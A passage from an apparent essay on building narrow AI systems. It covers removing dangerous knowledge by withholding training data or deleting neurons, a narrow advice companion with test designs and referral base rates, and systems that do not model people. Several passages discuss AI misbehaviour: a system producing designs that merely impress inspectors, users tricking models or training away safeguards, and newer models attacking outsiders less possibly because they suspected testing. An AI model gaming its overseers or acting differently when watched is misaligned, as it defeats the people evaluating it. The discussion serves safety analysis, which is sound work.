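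Their main experiment raises a serious difficulty because its networks needed broad training to learn a narrow skill. Each network saw a string of ones and zeros and had to say whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Four easy tasks used four positions each, and a hard task combined all sixteen. Of the 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 trained only on the hard task learned it, although they had at least as much practice at it. The likely reason is that the broadly trained networks first learned the four easy answers and then combined them.

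Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. Also, the easy tasks helped with the hard one because they were parts of it. Withholding chemistry texts would harm the companion in the same way only if they taught some part of judging a quarrel that novels, letters and advice columns did not. Following long chains of cause and effect could be such a part, but history and detective stories contain many such chains, and a builder could keep those in the training data.

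A builder could also train the narrow model on a general model's outputs, a process called *distillation*. Bengio and colleagues suggest this for science, so that a specialised model might gain a general model's ability to handle new cases without its knowledge of other fields. A general model could similarly write the companion's practice conversations. Some of the companion's judgement would then come from broad training, but that would not matter to a builder who only wanted to keep knowledge of chemistry out of it.

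### Three requests to the companion

Suppose a man asks the companion whether to attend his estranged son's wedding. His former wife has asked him to stay away, and his son has sent a printed invitation with no note. The companion needs to know about families, pride and what an invitation can mean, but needs no technical knowledge.

To test the companion on requests like this one, the builder should compare it with a general model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text. The cases should be new and mix the important facts with irrelevant ones, and people should rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The builder should also change one fact at a time and check how the advice responds. It should change if the son has phoned to say he hopes his father will come, but not if the wedding moves from a church to a hotel. If the companion does as well as the general model,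 it has not lost the social judgement that such requests need.

Suppose a woman writes that her mother is still low despite taking sertraline, an antidepressant, so she has started making her St John's wort tea every evening. The woman's brother laughs at herbal remedies, and she asks whether she has to tell him. A companion that knows no medicine might give a thoughtful answer about honesty between siblings but miss the danger to her mother. St John's wort combined with sertraline can cause serotonin syndrome, which is sometimes fatal, so the woman should stop making the tea and speak to a pharmacist or doctor.

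Bengio and colleagues write that a trustworthy AI should have low confidence when it lacks knowledge of a domain. But the companion may interpret a message as only a question about a brother, on which it has good reason to be confident. Their proposed method averages the predictions of many plausible theories, but it can't give weight to a theory the model can't formulate. The builder would have to keep some basic medical warnings in the training text or have a second system check each message for hazards.

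The test for hidden dangers needs pairs of messages that differ in only one technical fact. In one version the daughter makes St John's wort tea, and in the other she makes peppermint tea. The builder should count how often the companion warns her in each version, with and without the second system. Many of the hazards should be ones the builder did not deliberately include in the training text. Otherwise, the test would only measure whether the companion remembers a list.

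In the last request, a woman asks how to get her father, who has dementia, to apologise for insulting his carer. He has been much more confused than usual since yesterday. Sudden confusion in an older person often has a physical cause, such as an infection, and may need prompt treatment. The companion can't diagnose him, but it can recognise the sudden change. It should tell her to call a doctor today, and then help her talk to the carer.

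Drexler describes a rule that fits this request. A system that expects people to be concerned about something, but is unsure what they would approve of, should ask a human for advice, though not too often. Keeping the requests infrequent is hard. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains such a danger, and the companion refers 90 percent of the dangerous messages and 5 percent of the harmless ones to an expert. Out of 100,000 messages, it would make 90 necessary referrals and 4,995 needless ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its referrals would be necessary. Users would soon learn to ignore them. If it referred only 0.1 percent of the harmless messages, nearly half of its referrals would be necessary.

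A test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless messages would hide this problem. The builder needs many thousands of ordinary messages, including some about old people who are merely rude. Raters should also check whether the companion explains what it doesn't know and how urgent the matter is, because "consider consulting a professional" might leave the daughter waiting until Monday.

### A general model without a few dangerous subjects

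Removing only a few subjects from a general model requires much less separability than building the companion. The builder needs either developmental or functional separability, but only between those subjects and everything else. The model could keep what it knows about everyday medicine and household chemistry, so it could warn the daughter about the tea, while an attacker would lose help with the hardest steps of making a weapon. The published experiments support this design better than the companion, because they mostly withheld or removed one subject at a time.

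Removing a skill from a trained network is less dependable. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two unrelated families of odd-or-even tasks, then deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving performance on one family. A little further training often restored part of the networks' ability on the other. How much came back depended on a network's random starting values, even when the design and training data were the same. When the researchers first trained the network with a penalty that pushed all of a neuron's weights towards zero together, and then deleted neurons, the unwanted skill did not return.

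Even perfect removal of dangerous knowledge would not stop a model from lying to its users or flattering them. Customers also need some of that knowledge. A model that knows nothing about breaking into computers can't find the weaknesses in a hospital's network before a criminal does, so commercial developers have a reason to keep that knowledge and rely on the model to behave well.

### A technical system that does not model people

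*Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, calls for more research on the companion's opposite, a highly capable system that does not model human psychology or preferences. Building one would require developmental separability in the other direction, so that a model could gain technical ability without social knowledge. Programs that predict protein shapes show that this is possible in narrow fields.

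Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a system that designs a city's transport network, which people inspect before building. If the system has a detailed model of what impresses people, a design may look good only because it suits the inspectors. If it models only transport, looking good is better evidence that the design is good. They compare this to an exam, which is a worse measure of what students know about a subject when they have studied past papers instead of the subject. A system without a model of people would also be worse at manipulating them, and a programming error would be less likely to make it use information about what people want against them.

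Kumar and Garrabrant recognize that this would be hard to build. A transport network is for people, so the task itself contains information about them. Without a model of what people want, the system's instructions must cover everything that matters, or it may run a railway through a cemetery that nobody mentioned. Overseeing its reasoning could also teach it about its overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that training in an artificial virtual world would produce less knowledge of people than training on human text. Language models all learn from human text, so experiments on them reveal little about whether this design could work.

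The argument about inspections also counts against the companion, whose main skill is understanding people. Users may like an answer because it says what they hoped to hear, not because it is good advice, and raters in a blind test could make the same mistake. A builder should therefore also check how users are doing some months later, for example whether they are still speaking to their families.

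### Whether the lost usefulness is worth it

Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent AI systems in any domain are currently general ones. A narrow companion system would therefore probably have to compete with general models that are better at companionship. Its users would also find it inconvenient, because a conversation about a sick father soon turns to matters outside its scope, such as his tablets, his pension and the form for a parking permit. Once they have opened a general assistant for the form, they may well ask it about their father too.

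The companion's ignorance improves safety more if the capable general models are well guarded, since otherwise someone who wants help with a poison could get it from one of them. The ignorance also limits the harm the companion could do by itself if its training went wrong.

One could argue that general models with good conduct would make narrow ones unnecessary. A model that knows about St John's wort can warn the daughter, and if its conduct is good, it will refuse to help a poisoner. Drexler supports part of this view. He points out that a translation system may need to know about history, sport and chemistry even though it only translates, so developers can limit what a system does without limiting what it knows. But a translator is much easier to confine to its task than an assistant that accepts any request.

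This view's weakness is that it relies on the model continuing to behave well under pressure. Newer Claude models attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 did, but this may be because they suspected they were being tested. A user may also trick a model into behaving badly, or train away its good behaviour if its parameters are public. Missing knowledge is harder to get around, though a determined user can supply some of it.

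For everyday advice, a well-behaved general model looks like the better choice. Its lapses would usually harm few people, while the companion could miss a danger like the tea in ordinary use. But if a general model has knowledge that could help someone kill thousands, a single lapse might be enough to cause those deaths. The best use of narrowness is probably to remove that knowledge while leaving the model able to recognise everyday dangers.
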